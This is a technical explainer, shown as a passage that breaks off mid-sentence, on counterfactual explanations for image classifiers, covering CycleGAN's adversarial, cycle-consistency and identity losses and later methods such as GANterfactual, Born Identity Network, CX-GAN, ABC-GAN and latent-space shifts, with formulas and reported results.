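# CycleGAN and latent-space counterfactual explanations: what cycle-consistency preserves of the original input

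## Counterfactual explanations and how CycleGAN works

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns an image to a class, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, without giving reasons. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the image that the classifier assigns to a different class, shown to help explain the original decision. For example, someone can compare a chest X-ray classified as pneumonia with a nearly identical version classified as no pneumonia to see what differs.

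Saliency maps, which are more familiar than counterfactual explanations, highlight the regions of an image that influenced a decision. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2020) object in *GANterfactual* that these maps show which regions mattered but not what about them mattered. This is a limitation in medicine, where disease often appears as a change of texture, which a counterfactual shows directly.

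CycleGAN, introduced in 2017 to turn horses into zebras and photographs into Monet-style paintings, is one system that can produce such images. It has two networks that translate between two collections of images in opposite directions. Training penalises the networks when an image translated to the other collection and back differs from the original. This penalty does not fully guarantee that the translated image preserves the content of the original.

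### A changed decision and a small change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. Their example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000 a year, and with £45,000 the bank would have offered the money. Two demands sit inside that sentence. The decision has to change, and the input should change as little as possible. For a classifier $f$, an original $x$ and a desired output $y'$, the counterfactual is the $x'$ that solves

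$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term is large when the output is far from $y'$, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from $x$. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces the idea of counterfactual explanations to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, for whom "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S does. A counterfactual explanation can be correct even if the classifier is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "Were she not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" correctly describes his belief, even if the belief is unfounded.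 Similarly, a counterfactual for an X-ray classifier describes the classifier and may be wrong about pneumonia.

Lewis admitted that the similarity between worlds was the weak point of his account, and the distance $d$ has the same weakness. Wachter and colleagues encountered it in searches on the same small network, which predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the search gave race values like 0.3 and −1.0, although the data allow only 0 and 1. When they forced race to one of its two legal values, the search moved one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Rescaling each variable by its spread reduced the 8.4 to 2.9.

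### Why a search over pixels goes wrong

Three variables are easy to check, but a photograph has hundreds of thousands. Applied to a photograph, the same objective tends to return a useless image, one that looks exactly like the original but that the classifier puts in the other class. Security researchers call such images adversarial examples. One standard method changes every pixel by the same tiny amount, each in whichever direction pushes the classifier towards the target class. The individual changes are invisible, but together they flip the decision. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested, informally, that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that it is at least as important for a solution to come from a *possible* world as from a close one.

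So the two demands are not enough. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) asks why counterfactuals explain something and adversarial examples do not, if both solve the same optimisation problem. Freiesleben answers that an adversarial example has to be an *error* measured against the true label, which a counterfactual need not be, and that a counterfactual has to lie as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example can lie further away. In his examples with handwritten digits, a few dots scattered around a 0 make a classifier wrongly call it a 5, while a change to the lower-left stroke of a 6 turns it into a 5 for both the classifier and people. Only the second change shows a reader something about how the classifier separates digits.

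Current definitions therefore add a third requirement, plausibility. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) require a visual counterfactual to be valid (the prediction changes), close to the original, and plausible (it could pass for a real image of its kind). One way to achieve plausibility is to train classifiers that resist adversarial examples, but these are often markedly less accurate, and they do not explain the classifier already in use. Another is to make the change with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Such a model should not produce pixel noise, since real images do not contain it.

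Early work of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) report that the field has since moved rapidly towards diffusion and flow-matching models, which build an image from noise in many steps. CycleGAN is an older design, but medical imaging papers such as *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) still describe its loss functions.

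### Generator, discriminator and adversarial loss

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the training method on which CycleGAN rests. It uses two networks. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it is a real one from the training data. Training alternates between them: a step that makes $D$ better at telling real from generated, then a step that makes $G$'s output harder to tell apart. Both steps work on the same quantity, which $D$ maximises and $G$ minimises:

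$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The part of this that trains the generator is the adversarial loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proved what it achieves in the ideal case. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator returns $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the density of real images at $x$ and $p_g$ that of generated ones. Put this back into the objective and what remains for the generator to minimise is

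$$-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. At the optimum, the generator's images have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every image.

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and real training meets neither condition. More importantly for counterfactuals, the proof is about two populations of images and establishes nothing about any individual image.

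### Two piles of images and no pairs

Turning a healthy X-ray into a diseased one is a case of image-to-image translation, which changes the features that distinguish one domain from another and leaves the rest alone. Mertes and colleagues observe that this is nearly the definition of a counterfactual explanation. The obvious way to learn a translation is from pairs, which here would be two X-rays of the same chest that differ only in the pneumonia. Hospitals don't have such pairs, only separate collections of healthy and diseased X-rays from different people.

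Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, wanted to learn to translate between two image domains, $X$ and $Y$, using only an unpaired set of images from each. If the generator $G$ takes an image $x$ from $X$ instead of the random input $z$, and the adversarial loss trains it to produce outputs that look like members of $Y$, it becomes a rough translator.

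The adversarial loss does not determine which output belongs to which input. Suppose $X$ holds healthy X-rays of three patients and $Y$ holds three diseased ones. $G$ could send each healthy image to the diseased one that resembles it most, or it could shuffle them and produce realistic diseased X-rays of the wrong patients. All six ways of matching the inputs to the outputs produce the same set of outputs, and the discriminator cannot tell them apart because it does not receive the inputs. Zhu and colleagues note that infinitely many mappings induce the same distribution. They add that in practice the adversarial loss alone often leads to mode collapse, where every input maps to the same output.

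### The CycleGAN objective, term by term

Their remedy is borrowed from human translators, who check a text by having someone translate it back. Alongside $G$, which goes from $X$ to $Y$, CycleGAN trains a second generator $F$, which goes from $Y$ to $X$. Each domain has its own discriminator, $D_X$ and $D_Y$. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y,X,Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X,Y,X)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F).$$

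The first two terms are adversarial losses, one per direction. The first pushes the distribution of $G$'s outputs towards that of real images from $Y$, and the second does the same for $F$ and $X$. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors because this made training more stable. Their discriminators score overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, a little over a quarter of the width of a 256-pixel image, rather than the whole image, so the adversarial losses mostly encourage local realism.

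The third term is the cycle-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x))-x\|_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y))-y\|_1\big].$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute pixel differences. The loss is the average distance between an image and its round-trip reconstruction, computed once for each starting domain. Zhu and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 10, and they kept both the adversarial and the cycle terms after testing the objective with parts removed.

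The cycle loss compares $x$ with $F(G(x))$, the image translated to the other domain and back, but never with the counterfactual $G(x)$. CycleGAN's objective has no term corresponding to Wachter and colleagues' distance $d(x,x')$ between an input and its counterfactual. It constrains $G(x)$ only indirectly, because if $F$ can rebuild $x$ from $G(x)$, then $G(x)$ must still contain whatever was particular to $x$. That information need not be in a form that anyone can see.

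Zhu and colleagues found a harmless instance of the gap themselves. When they trained CycleGAN to turn Monet's paintings into photographs, daytime paintings often came out as photographs of sunsets. Sunsets occur among real photographs, so the adversarial loss has no objection, and as long as $F$ turns the sunset tint back, neither does the cycle loss. (Such alternative solutions exist quite generally, which is a matter for proof.) For this task and one other they added an identity loss:

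$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(y)-y\|_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(x)-x\|_1\big].$$

The identity loss gives $G$ an image that already belongs to its target domain and penalises any change to it. Training $G$ to leave real daytime photographs unchanged should make it less likely to redden daytime paintings, and the colours did hold better. The effect on the images to be translated is only indirect, since the loss is never computed on them. Zhu and colleagues gave the identity loss half the weight of the cycle loss, while Mertes and colleagues, who trained on X-rays, gave it a tenth.

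### One chest X-ray, there and back

Mertes and colleagues used frontal chest X-rays from a public competition of the Radiological Society of North America and reduced them to 512 by 512 pixels. Their training set held 6,195 images labeled Normal and 4,208 labeled Lung Opacity, a whitish clouding that often indicates pneumonia. Let $X$ be the Normal images and $Y$ the Lung Opacity images.

Given a normal X-ray $x$, $G$ produces $G(x)$, ideally the same ribs, heart and lungs with clouding added. $D_Y$ scores $G(x)$ patch by patch against real opaque X-rays. $F$ then turns $G(x)$ into $F(G(x))$, in which the clouding should be gone, and the cycle loss compares the result with $x$ at each of the 262,144 pixels. This discourages changes such as swapping in another patient's ribcage, because it would then be hard to recover the original ribcage with $F$. In the examples that Mertes and colleagues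 print, the main structure of the lungs survives and the opacity changes.

The other cycle starts with an X-ray of a patient whose left lung is clouded near the base. $F$ produces an image of a clear chest, which $D_X$ scores against real normal X-rays. $G$ then has to restore the clouding, and the cycle loss penalizes any difference from the original in location, outline or density. But if $F$ works as intended, the clear image shows no trace of where the clouding was, so $G$ has no visible cue for where to put it. Either the reconstruction error is permanent, or $F$ leaves some of the opacity behind, or the clear image carries the information in a form too faint to notice.

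In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) describe the design as relying on the "hope" that the generator will store the information it needs about the source in meaningful elements of the output. In their experiments with aerial photographs and maps, the generator encoded much of that information in a hidden signal instead.

### Latent space, and why CycleGAN does not search one

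A latent space is the space of internal codes from which a generative model produces images. In the original GAN, the code is the random list $z$. Each $z$ gives one image, and Goodfellow and colleagues showed that moving in a straight line from one code to another gradually turns one handwritten digit into another. This suggests another way to make counterfactuals, which is to find the code of the original image, move it until the classifier changes its decision, and turn the new code back into an image. With a good generator, most codes give plausible images. Bender and colleagues use this approach with codes from a pretrained vision model.

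A standard CycleGAN converts one image into another in a single pass, without searching a latent space. Its internal activations, called feature maps, are not a compact description of the image. For a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, Zhu and colleagues' generator reduces the picture to a 64 by 64 grid with 256 numbers at each position, or about 1.05 million numbers, compared with fewer than 200,000 in the image itself. The generator is not trained to make these activations follow a distribution that one could sample from, and the usual system provides no way to adjust them.

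Zhu and colleagues say that CycleGAN can be viewed as two autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and rebuild the input from it, except that the code for $x$ is the translated image $G(x)$. They also ran CoGAN, an earlier system that translates by finding one shared code and rendering it in either domain, and noted that its shared code was incompatible with their image-to-image network. A latent-space counterfactual is therefore a related but different design. One can also require a round trip on codes, but this preserves the code, and the image only to the extent that the code determines it.

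### Realism, preservation and faithfulness

A counterfactual image can be good or bad in three separate ways, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

*Realism* means that the image looks like a real member of the target domain. The adversarial loss encourages only realism, so it doesn't penalize a crisp, healthy X-ray of a different patient.

*Preservation* means that features of the original that don't need to change with the class remain visible in the counterfactual. In an X-ray, these would be the shape of the ribs, the size of the heart, or a pacemaker. The cycle-consistency and identity losses are meant to encourage preservation, but both do so indirectly. Preservation does not require realism, since an adversarial example preserves practically everything in the original.

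*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the changes shown are those that the classifier's decision depends on. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia by a letter that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A translation that clears the lungs but leaves the letter alone is realistic and preserves the original well, but it is wrong as an explanation. The CycleGAN objective does not prevent this, because it does not include the classifier. CycleGAN learns what separates two sets of training images, and Mertes and colleagues note that a classifier may ignore some of those features and will also make mistakes. They add a counterfactual loss, which penalises the system when the classifier does not assign the generated image to the intended class.

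Even when the decision changes, the counterfactual may not show what the classifier relies on. If the image both clears the lungs and removes the letter, the decision flips, and a reader will probably credit the lungs. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes a subtler problem, in which even a realistic change can flip the decision by exploiting a local quirk of the classifier's decision function that does not represent its broader behavior.

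An explanation can also be faithful without having the other virtues. Freiesleben cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples come from features that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. If that is right, the invisible perturbation shows fairly accurately what the classifier responds to, but it is useless to the person looking at it.

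## Training a CycleGAN to change a classifier's decision

Because the classifier plays no part in training a plain CycleGAN, $G$ learns whatever distinguishes the normal X-rays from the opaque ones, whether or not the classifier uses it. Suppose the opaque X-rays came more often from very ill patients with electrodes on their chests. Training would then push $G$ to draw electrodes, because they make its output look more like a member of $Y$, even if the classifier had learned to ignore them. The electrodes in the counterfactual would reflect a real pattern in the hospital's data, but someone who saw them might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on them.

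Mertes and colleagues point out that even a perfect classifier would not remove the problem, because a class may have several redundant features and the classifier needs only some of them. When a real classifier makes a mistake, its decision also differs from the label, so the translation is based on the label when the explanation should be based on the decision. GANterfactual, which appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2022, therefore adds the classifier to the CycleGAN objective.

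### The counterfactual loss

The method needs a classifier that returns a probability for each class. Write $C(\cdot)=(p_X,p_Y)$ for the probabilities of normal and opacity. The counterfactual loss is the squared distance between these probabilities and a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|C(G(x))-(0,1)\|_2^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|C(F(y))-(1,0)\|_2^2\big].$$

An image from $G$ has zero loss only if the classifier is completely certain that it shows opacity, and an image from $F$ only if the classifier is completely certain that it is normal. The classifier stays fixed, and its output only determines the direction in which the generators change their images.

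The target does not have to be $(0,1)$. Mertes and colleagues mention $(0.49,0.51)$ as an alternative that would keep counterfactuals close to the decision boundary, where the two probabilities are equal. Take one normal X-ray $x$ and suppose the classifier gives $G(x)$ the probabilities $(0.30,0.70)$, so the decision has already changed. With the target $(0,1)$ the loss is $0.30^2+0.30^2=0.18$. With the target $(0.49,0.51)$ it is $0.19^2+0.19^2\approx0.072$. The same calculation for other outputs shows where each target pushes the generator:

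| Output for $G(x)$: normal, opacity | Decision changed | Loss, target (0, 1) | Loss, target (0.49, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05 | no | 1.805 | 0.423 |
| 0.49, 0.51 | yes | 0.480 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.70 | yes | 0.180 | 0.072 |
| 0.02, 0.98 | yes | 0.001 | 0.442 |

With the target $(0,1)$, a generator that has just changed the decision can still reduce its loss from 0.480 to almost zero by adding more clouding, which is why the counterfactuals look exaggerated. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, require the smallest change that alters the outcome. Mertes and colleagues deliberately chose larger changes so that people without medical training could see them, and they tested the images on such people in a user study. They concede that experts might find the changes overdone.

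With the target $(0.49,0.51)$, squared error penalizes opacity probabilities of 0.53 and 0.49 equally, although only 0.53 changes the decision. A generator trained this way would probably leave the decision unchanged for more images. Mertes and colleagues had not tested this target thoroughly.

### Five terms and their weights

The full objective adds the counterfactual loss and the identity loss to the three terms of the plain CycleGAN:

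$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X)+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}+\mu\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}+\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}.$$

Mertes and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data with a cycle weight $\lambda$ of 10, an identity weight $\mu$ of 1, and a counterfactual weight $\gamma$ of 1. These weights do not show which loss dominates, because the counterfactual loss compares probabilities and cannot exceed 2 for one image, while the cycle and identity losses compare pixel values.

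The counterfactual loss is added to the adversarial losses, which still reward $G$ for reproducing every difference between the two labelled collections. In the electrode example, the counterfactual loss makes $G$ include something that the classifier responds to, but does not penalize it for drawing electrodes. The counterfactual can therefore show both the dataset difference and the features the classifier uses, and a reader has no way to tell which is which.

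### The flip-rate test

The classifier in the experiment was a slightly modified AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which reached 91.7% accuracy on held-out X-rays. Mertes and colleagues did not try to improve it because they wanted a system that could explain wrong decisions as well as right ones. For each of the 2,972 held-out X-rays, they recorded the classifier's decision, translated the image, and classified the result. They did this once with the counterfactual loss and once with the original CycleGAN. The percentages in the table come from their paper, and the counts are calculated from those percentages.

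| Held-out X-rays | Plain CycleGAN | With counterfactual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,770 normal | 34.58% (612) | 99.77% (1,766) |
| 1,202 opacity | 42.43% (510) | 87.19% (1,048) |
| All 2,972 | 37.75% (1,122) | 94.68% (2,814) |

The plain CycleGAN changed fewer than 40% of the classifier's decisions. The differences between the datasets may not fully match what the classifier uses, or the translations may have been too weak. For example, adding a little clouding to an X-ray can move it towards the target class without changing the decision. The test cannot separate these two causes, but it does show that one cannot assume a plain CycleGAN's output is a counterfactual without checking the classifier's decision.

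Of the 158 failures with the counterfactual loss, 154 began as opacity images, which Mertes and colleagues note are harder for the system to convert. One possible reason is that the cycle loss rewards $F$ for leaving some of the clouding as a cue for $G$. There were also fewer opacity images to learn from, and the classifier's decision may be harder to change in that direction.

A flip rate is a poor measure of how good an explanation is. The counterfactual loss trains the generators to flip this particular classifier, so a high rate mainly confirms that the training worked. An adversarial perturbation would also score highly, and so would a realistic X-ray of a different patient. Mertes and colleagues say the test was not meant to assess how well the images work as explanations. They judged preservation of the original input by looking at examples.

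The test also doesn't show how the decision changed. The generators are trained using the classifier's gradients, which can also be used to compute adversarial examples. $G$ could add visible clouding along with a faint pattern that causes most of the change in the decision. The discriminators should penalize obvious noise, but they may fail to detect a pattern too weak to see. One could check for this by giving the images to another classifier trained separately on the same X-rays. If its decisions changed too, the original change would be less likely to come from a quirk of the first classifier.

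The approach also scales poorly with the number of classes, because each CycleGAN handles only one pair. A classifier with $k$ classes requires $k(k-1)/2$ CycleGANs, which is 3 for 3 classes, 45 for 10, and 499,500 for 1,000. Mertes and colleagues therefore recommend the approach for classifiers with few classes.

### Adding a change to the original

A generator that produces the whole counterfactual has to redraw every rib, even those that should stay the same. It could instead produce only the change. Oh, Yoon and Suk (2020), in *Born Identity Network*, used a network that takes an image $x$ and any target class $y$ and returns a change map $M_{x,y}$, an array of the same size as the image. The counterfactual is the sum

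$$\tilde{x}=x+M_{x,y}.$$

Because the target class is an input, one network covers all pairs of classes. Its first half is a copy of the classifier's feature-extraction layers, which Oh and colleagues kept fixed. A discriminator scores whether $\tilde{x}$ looks real, and a second loss penalizes the network when the classifier does not assign $\tilde{x}$ to the class $y$.

Wherever the map $M$ is zero, the original pixel is unchanged. But adding a map to the input does not by itself make the map zero anywhere. For any image $x'$, the map $x'-x$ turns $x$ into $x'$, so the network could still replace one patient's image with another's. A further loss discourages this by penalizing the size of the map, using the sum of a weighted $\|M\|_1$ and a weighted $\|M\|_2$. Since $M$ is the difference between the counterfactual and the original, this loss is a version of Wachter and colleagues' distance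 $d(x,x')$, which the CycleGAN objective lacks.

For the return trip, the network receives $\tilde{x}$ and, as its target, the probabilities that the classifier gave the original image. The reconstruction is $\tilde{x}$ plus a new map, and the cycle loss compares it with $x$. Because $\tilde{x}$ is already $x$ plus a map, the original cancels:

$$\|(\tilde{x}+M_{\tilde{x},C(x)})-x\|_1=\|M_{x,y}+M_{\tilde{x},C(x)}\|_1.$$

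The cycle loss requires only that each map undo the other, so a very large change can satisfy it as well as a small one. This reversibility matters here because the discriminator scores only whether an image looks real and gives the network no signal about which class to produce.

Oh and colleagues measured what each loss contributes by removing it and training again. They scored the maps by their normalised cross-correlation with a true change map, which measures how well two patterns agree regardless of their overall strength. One dataset, 3D Shapes, consists of computer-drawn objects that differ in colour, so the true change is known. The other consists of brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). For 12 of the people in it, there were scans from before and after they developed Alzheimer's disease, and subtracting the earlier scan from the later one gave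 a real change map. Oh and colleagues report a positive and a negative score for each dataset. These are the positive ones:

| Loss removed | 3D Shapes | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.537 | 0.364 |
| Cycle consistency | 0.501 | 0.279 |
| Size of the map | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| Classifier | 0.213 | 0.066 |

Removing the cycle loss did the least damage in both columns, though on the brain scans it mattered nearly as much as the penalty on size. The classifier's loss mattered most. The brain-scan results come from only 12 people, so small differences there deserve little weight.

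Paired scans from before and after the illness are rare, and unpaired methods have to do without them. But they show what the disease did to the brain, and the classifier may rely on something else. It classified only 73.79% of the brain scans correctly across three classes (normal, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease). A map that faithfully showed the basis of the classifier's mistakes would match the real atrophy less closely and so score lower.

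The simpler dataset allows a direct check on preservation, because an ideal network would return an empty map when the object is already red and the target colour is also red. The network that Oh and colleagues trained returned small changes in every colour channel. For changes to other colours, the object's shape and size stayed about the same, and the classifier assigned 99.12% of the synthesised images to the intended class. Oh and colleagues attribute the unchanged features to the penalty on the size of the map.

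### CX-GAN, a change map without a classifier

Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, built CX-GAN, a CycleGAN that adds a change map $M(x)$ to a diseased image to make it look healthy. An ordinary generator then turns the result back into the diseased original. They left out the classifier because a classifier may need only part of a tumour to reach its decision, whereas a doctor wants to see all of it.

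CX-GAN therefore shows the dataset difference by design. Its images show how a scan differs from a healthy one, which is useful in diagnosis, but they do not explain any classifier's decision. Its objective also has no penalty on the size of the map $M(x)$. Writing the output as $x+M(x)$ makes it easy to learn to leave a pixel unchanged, but without a size penalty it does not rule out any output, so preserving the patient's own anatomy depends entirely on the cycle loss.

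Zia and colleagues measured how closely the maps matched outlines of the true lesions, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the map and outline share divided by the total area they cover. The most informative comparison is with VA-GAN, an earlier system that also adds a learned map to the diseased image but doesn't translate the result back. On brain tumours, CX-GAN scored 91.4 out of 100 and VA-GAN scored 89.5. On chest X-rays with tuberculosis, CX-GAN scored 74.73 and VA-GAN scored 29.15.

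Taken at face value, the results show that the round trip made little difference for tumours, which are easy to see, and a great difference for the subtler signs of tuberculosis. But the VA-GAN result on tuberculosis has a problem. Zia and colleagues also report the Dice score, another measure of overlap, which equals $2I/(1+I)$ for a single image with IoU $I$. Because this curve flattens as $I$ grows, the average Dice score over a set of images cannot exceed the value that the formula gives for the average IoU. An average IoU of 29.15 gives a maximum of 45.1, but the reported Dice score is 53.91. At least one of the two reported numbers must be wrong, unless they come from different images or different ways of averaging.

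Zia and colleagues also checked preservation, which overlap with a lesion does not measure directly. They blanked out the tumour in both the original and the counterfactual and computed the structural similarity of the rest, where 1 means a perfect match. The result was 0.7459 for the brain scans and 0.6701 for a set of artificial images. These scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that CX-GAN preserves the structure of the input, because they give no score for another method and unchanged healthy tissue would score close to 1. The blanked-out areas are identical in both images, so including them in the calculation would have raised the score.

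*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, a 2026 paper by one of the three CX-GAN authors, moves the map to the reverse translation, from healthy back to diseased. An unrestricted generator first turns the diseased scan $x$ into a healthy one, $G(x)$. A second network then takes $G(x)$ and produces a map that should restore the original scan when added to $G(x)$. The paper's overlap scores for CX-GAN are the same as those in the 2023 paper, so they are not a second test of the idea.

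Moving the map changes what the network that draws it must do to satisfy the cycle loss. In the 2023 design, this network receives the diseased scan, in which the tumour is visible. In the 2026 design, it receives only $G(x)$ and has no visible cue, as was the case for the generator that had to restore the clouding in a clear X-ray. The better the map matches the tumour, the more reason there is to suspect that the healthy-looking scan contains a hidden signal. The 2026 design also loses any benefit that adding a map might bring to the counterfactual $G(x)$, because an ordinary generator produces the whole image.

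### One generator for every class

Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, likewise replace the many pairwise models with a single generator. It receives the image, the classifier's current prediction $y_M$, the desired prediction $y_T$ and some random noise $z$, and produces the counterfactual $x_{CF}$ in one pass. To return, the same generator runs again with the desired and current predictions exchanged. For one image, the generator's loss in their experiment with photographs of faces was

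$$0.5\,\mathrm{CE}(C(x_{CF}),y_T)+2\,\|x-x_{CF}\|_1+2\,\|x-G(x_{CF},C(x_{CF}),y_M,z)\|_1+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}.$$

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The next term is the direct distance between the counterfactual and the original. The cycle loss follows with the same weight, and then the adversarial loss.

The system needs no true labels, because the discriminator learns what a "smiling" face looks like from the faces that the classifier predicts to be smiling, including its mistakes. The difference between the two collections is therefore closer to what the classifier uses than in GANterfactual, which divides its images by true label. The collections can still differ in ways that don't affect the classifier. If the faces predicted to be smiling tend to have brighter backgrounds, the discriminator will reward a brighter background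 even if the classifier ignores it.

This generator redraws the whole image, so its design does not guarantee that any of the original is preserved. The distance term discourages every change, including the necessary ones. It would penalise a brighter background even if the generator darkened it again on the way back, whereas the cycle loss would allow this, as it allowed the sunsets in Zhu and colleagues' photographs. When the generator removes a smile, the cycle loss is stricter. The distance term penalises only the changed pixels around the mouth, while the cycle loss also requires the generator to restore the person's own teeth, which a closed mouth does not show.

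When Van Looveren and colleagues applied the same framework to tables of census data, they dropped the cycle loss and kept only the adversarial, distance and classifier terms. The resulting counterfactuals were still closer as a group to the real data than those from two established search methods. The framework can therefore work without the cycle loss, although a table with 12 columns has no image details, such as ribs or teeth, that could be lost without it.

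They also trained a Born Identity Network on the faces, which they had sorted into four classes by age and smile. They compared realism using the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, with lower values better. Their own generator scored 5.76 and the Born Identity Network 96.56. The Born Identity Network tended to put much the same smile on every face. This is a weakness of that implementation, but they were testing it against their own method and had to adjust the Born Identity Network's training to make it work at all. The distance compares whole sets of images, so it does not measure whether a person is still recognisable or whether the change is faithful to the classifier.

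Because the desired prediction is an input, the generator can also accept intermediate probabilities. Mertes and colleagues had to choose between $(0,1)$ and $(0.49,0.51)$ before training. A single conditional generator could in principle produce a counterfactual with a barely changed decision for an expert and one with a confident decision for a layperson.

### Restricting where the change may go

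A penalty makes unnecessary changes expensive without ruling them out. A mask can rule them out. Let $A$ be an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel, and let the counterfactual be

$$x'=A\odot G(x)+(1-A)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $A$ is 0, the output is a copy of the original, and no amount of training can alter that.

*ABC-GAN* (Mindlin, Schilling and Cimiano, 2023) applies this protected background to CycleGAN. It selects the regions that may change with GradCAM++, which computes a saliency map from the classifier's internal activations, and the generator determines what to put there. It also keeps a counterfactual loss. The cycle loss is zero in the protected background as long as the return translation protects the same pixels. Inside the regions that may change, it still serves to keep the generator from replacing the patient's bone or lung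 with someone else's.

Mindlin and colleagues tested ABC-GAN on two X-ray datasets. On the MURA bone X-rays, it changed the classifier's decision for 99% of the images and beat the competing methods on every measure. On the RSNA chest X-rays, they claim an advantage only for small changes and similarity to the original. Some of that similarity comes from the design, because a system that copies most of the image will score well on similarity even if it generates the rest poorly.

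Masks also help make explanations faithful. If two images differ only inside a region and the classifier's decision changes, the cause must lie in that region. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2025) gives this as the main reason for allowing changes only in a region fixed in advance. It argues that without this limit, changes spread across the image and blend together, so readers can credit whichever change fits what they already believe.

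However, the conclusion is only as specific as the region. A faint adversarial pattern inside the mask can flip the decision just as it could in the whole image. Errors in the saliency map also limit what ABC-GAN can show. If the classifier relies on a letter in the corner and GradCAM++ fails to mark it, the counterfactual cannot show the letter changing. Some changes do not fit in a small region. Clouding at the base of one lung does, but Alzheimer's disease affected the ventricles, cortex and hippocampus together in the brain scans that Oh and colleagues studied.

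## Making the round trip in a latent space

A mask limits where a counterfactual may differ from the original, whereas a latent space limits the counterfactual to images that a particular generator can produce. Latent-space methods encode the image, use a rule or a small network to adjust the code until the classifier's output changes, and decode the new code. The generator should be unable to produce the pixel noise of an adversarial example, but it may also be unable to reproduce some details of the original.

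### Following the classifier's gradient

The simplest way to move a code is to follow the classifier's gradient, as Cohen, Brooks and colleagues do in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021). They train an autoencoder on chest X-rays, with an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, separately from the classifier $f$. For an X-ray $x$ with code $z=E(x)$, the shifted code and its image are

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x'_\lambda=D(z_\lambda).$$

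The gradient measures, for each number in the code, how much the classifier's prediction would rise if that number rose slightly. A positive $\lambda$ strengthens whatever raises the prediction, and a negative $\lambda$ weakens it. Decoding the results for a series of $\lambda$ values gives a short animation in which, for example, an enlarged heart shrinks.

The gradient passes through the decoder, so the image changes only in ways the decoder can produce, whereas an adversarial attack applies the same kind of gradient directly to the pixels. The method needs no further training and works with any differentiable classifier. It has no cycle term or distance penalty, so preservation depends on the autoencoder and on keeping $\lambda$ small. Cohen and colleagues choose the range of $\lambda$ so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. A 30% fall need not change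 the decision, so some of these images are not counterfactuals in the strict sense.

### Learning the move and its reverse

Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, bring CycleGAN's round trip into the latent space. Their method, C3LT, starts from a finished classifier $f$, a finished generator $G$ and, where one exists, a finished encoder $E$, and leaves all three unchanged. It learns only two transformations of the code. One, $g$, moves codes from the original class towards the target class, and the other, $h$, moves them back. In the digit and clothing experiments, each is a small network with two layers. For an image $x$,

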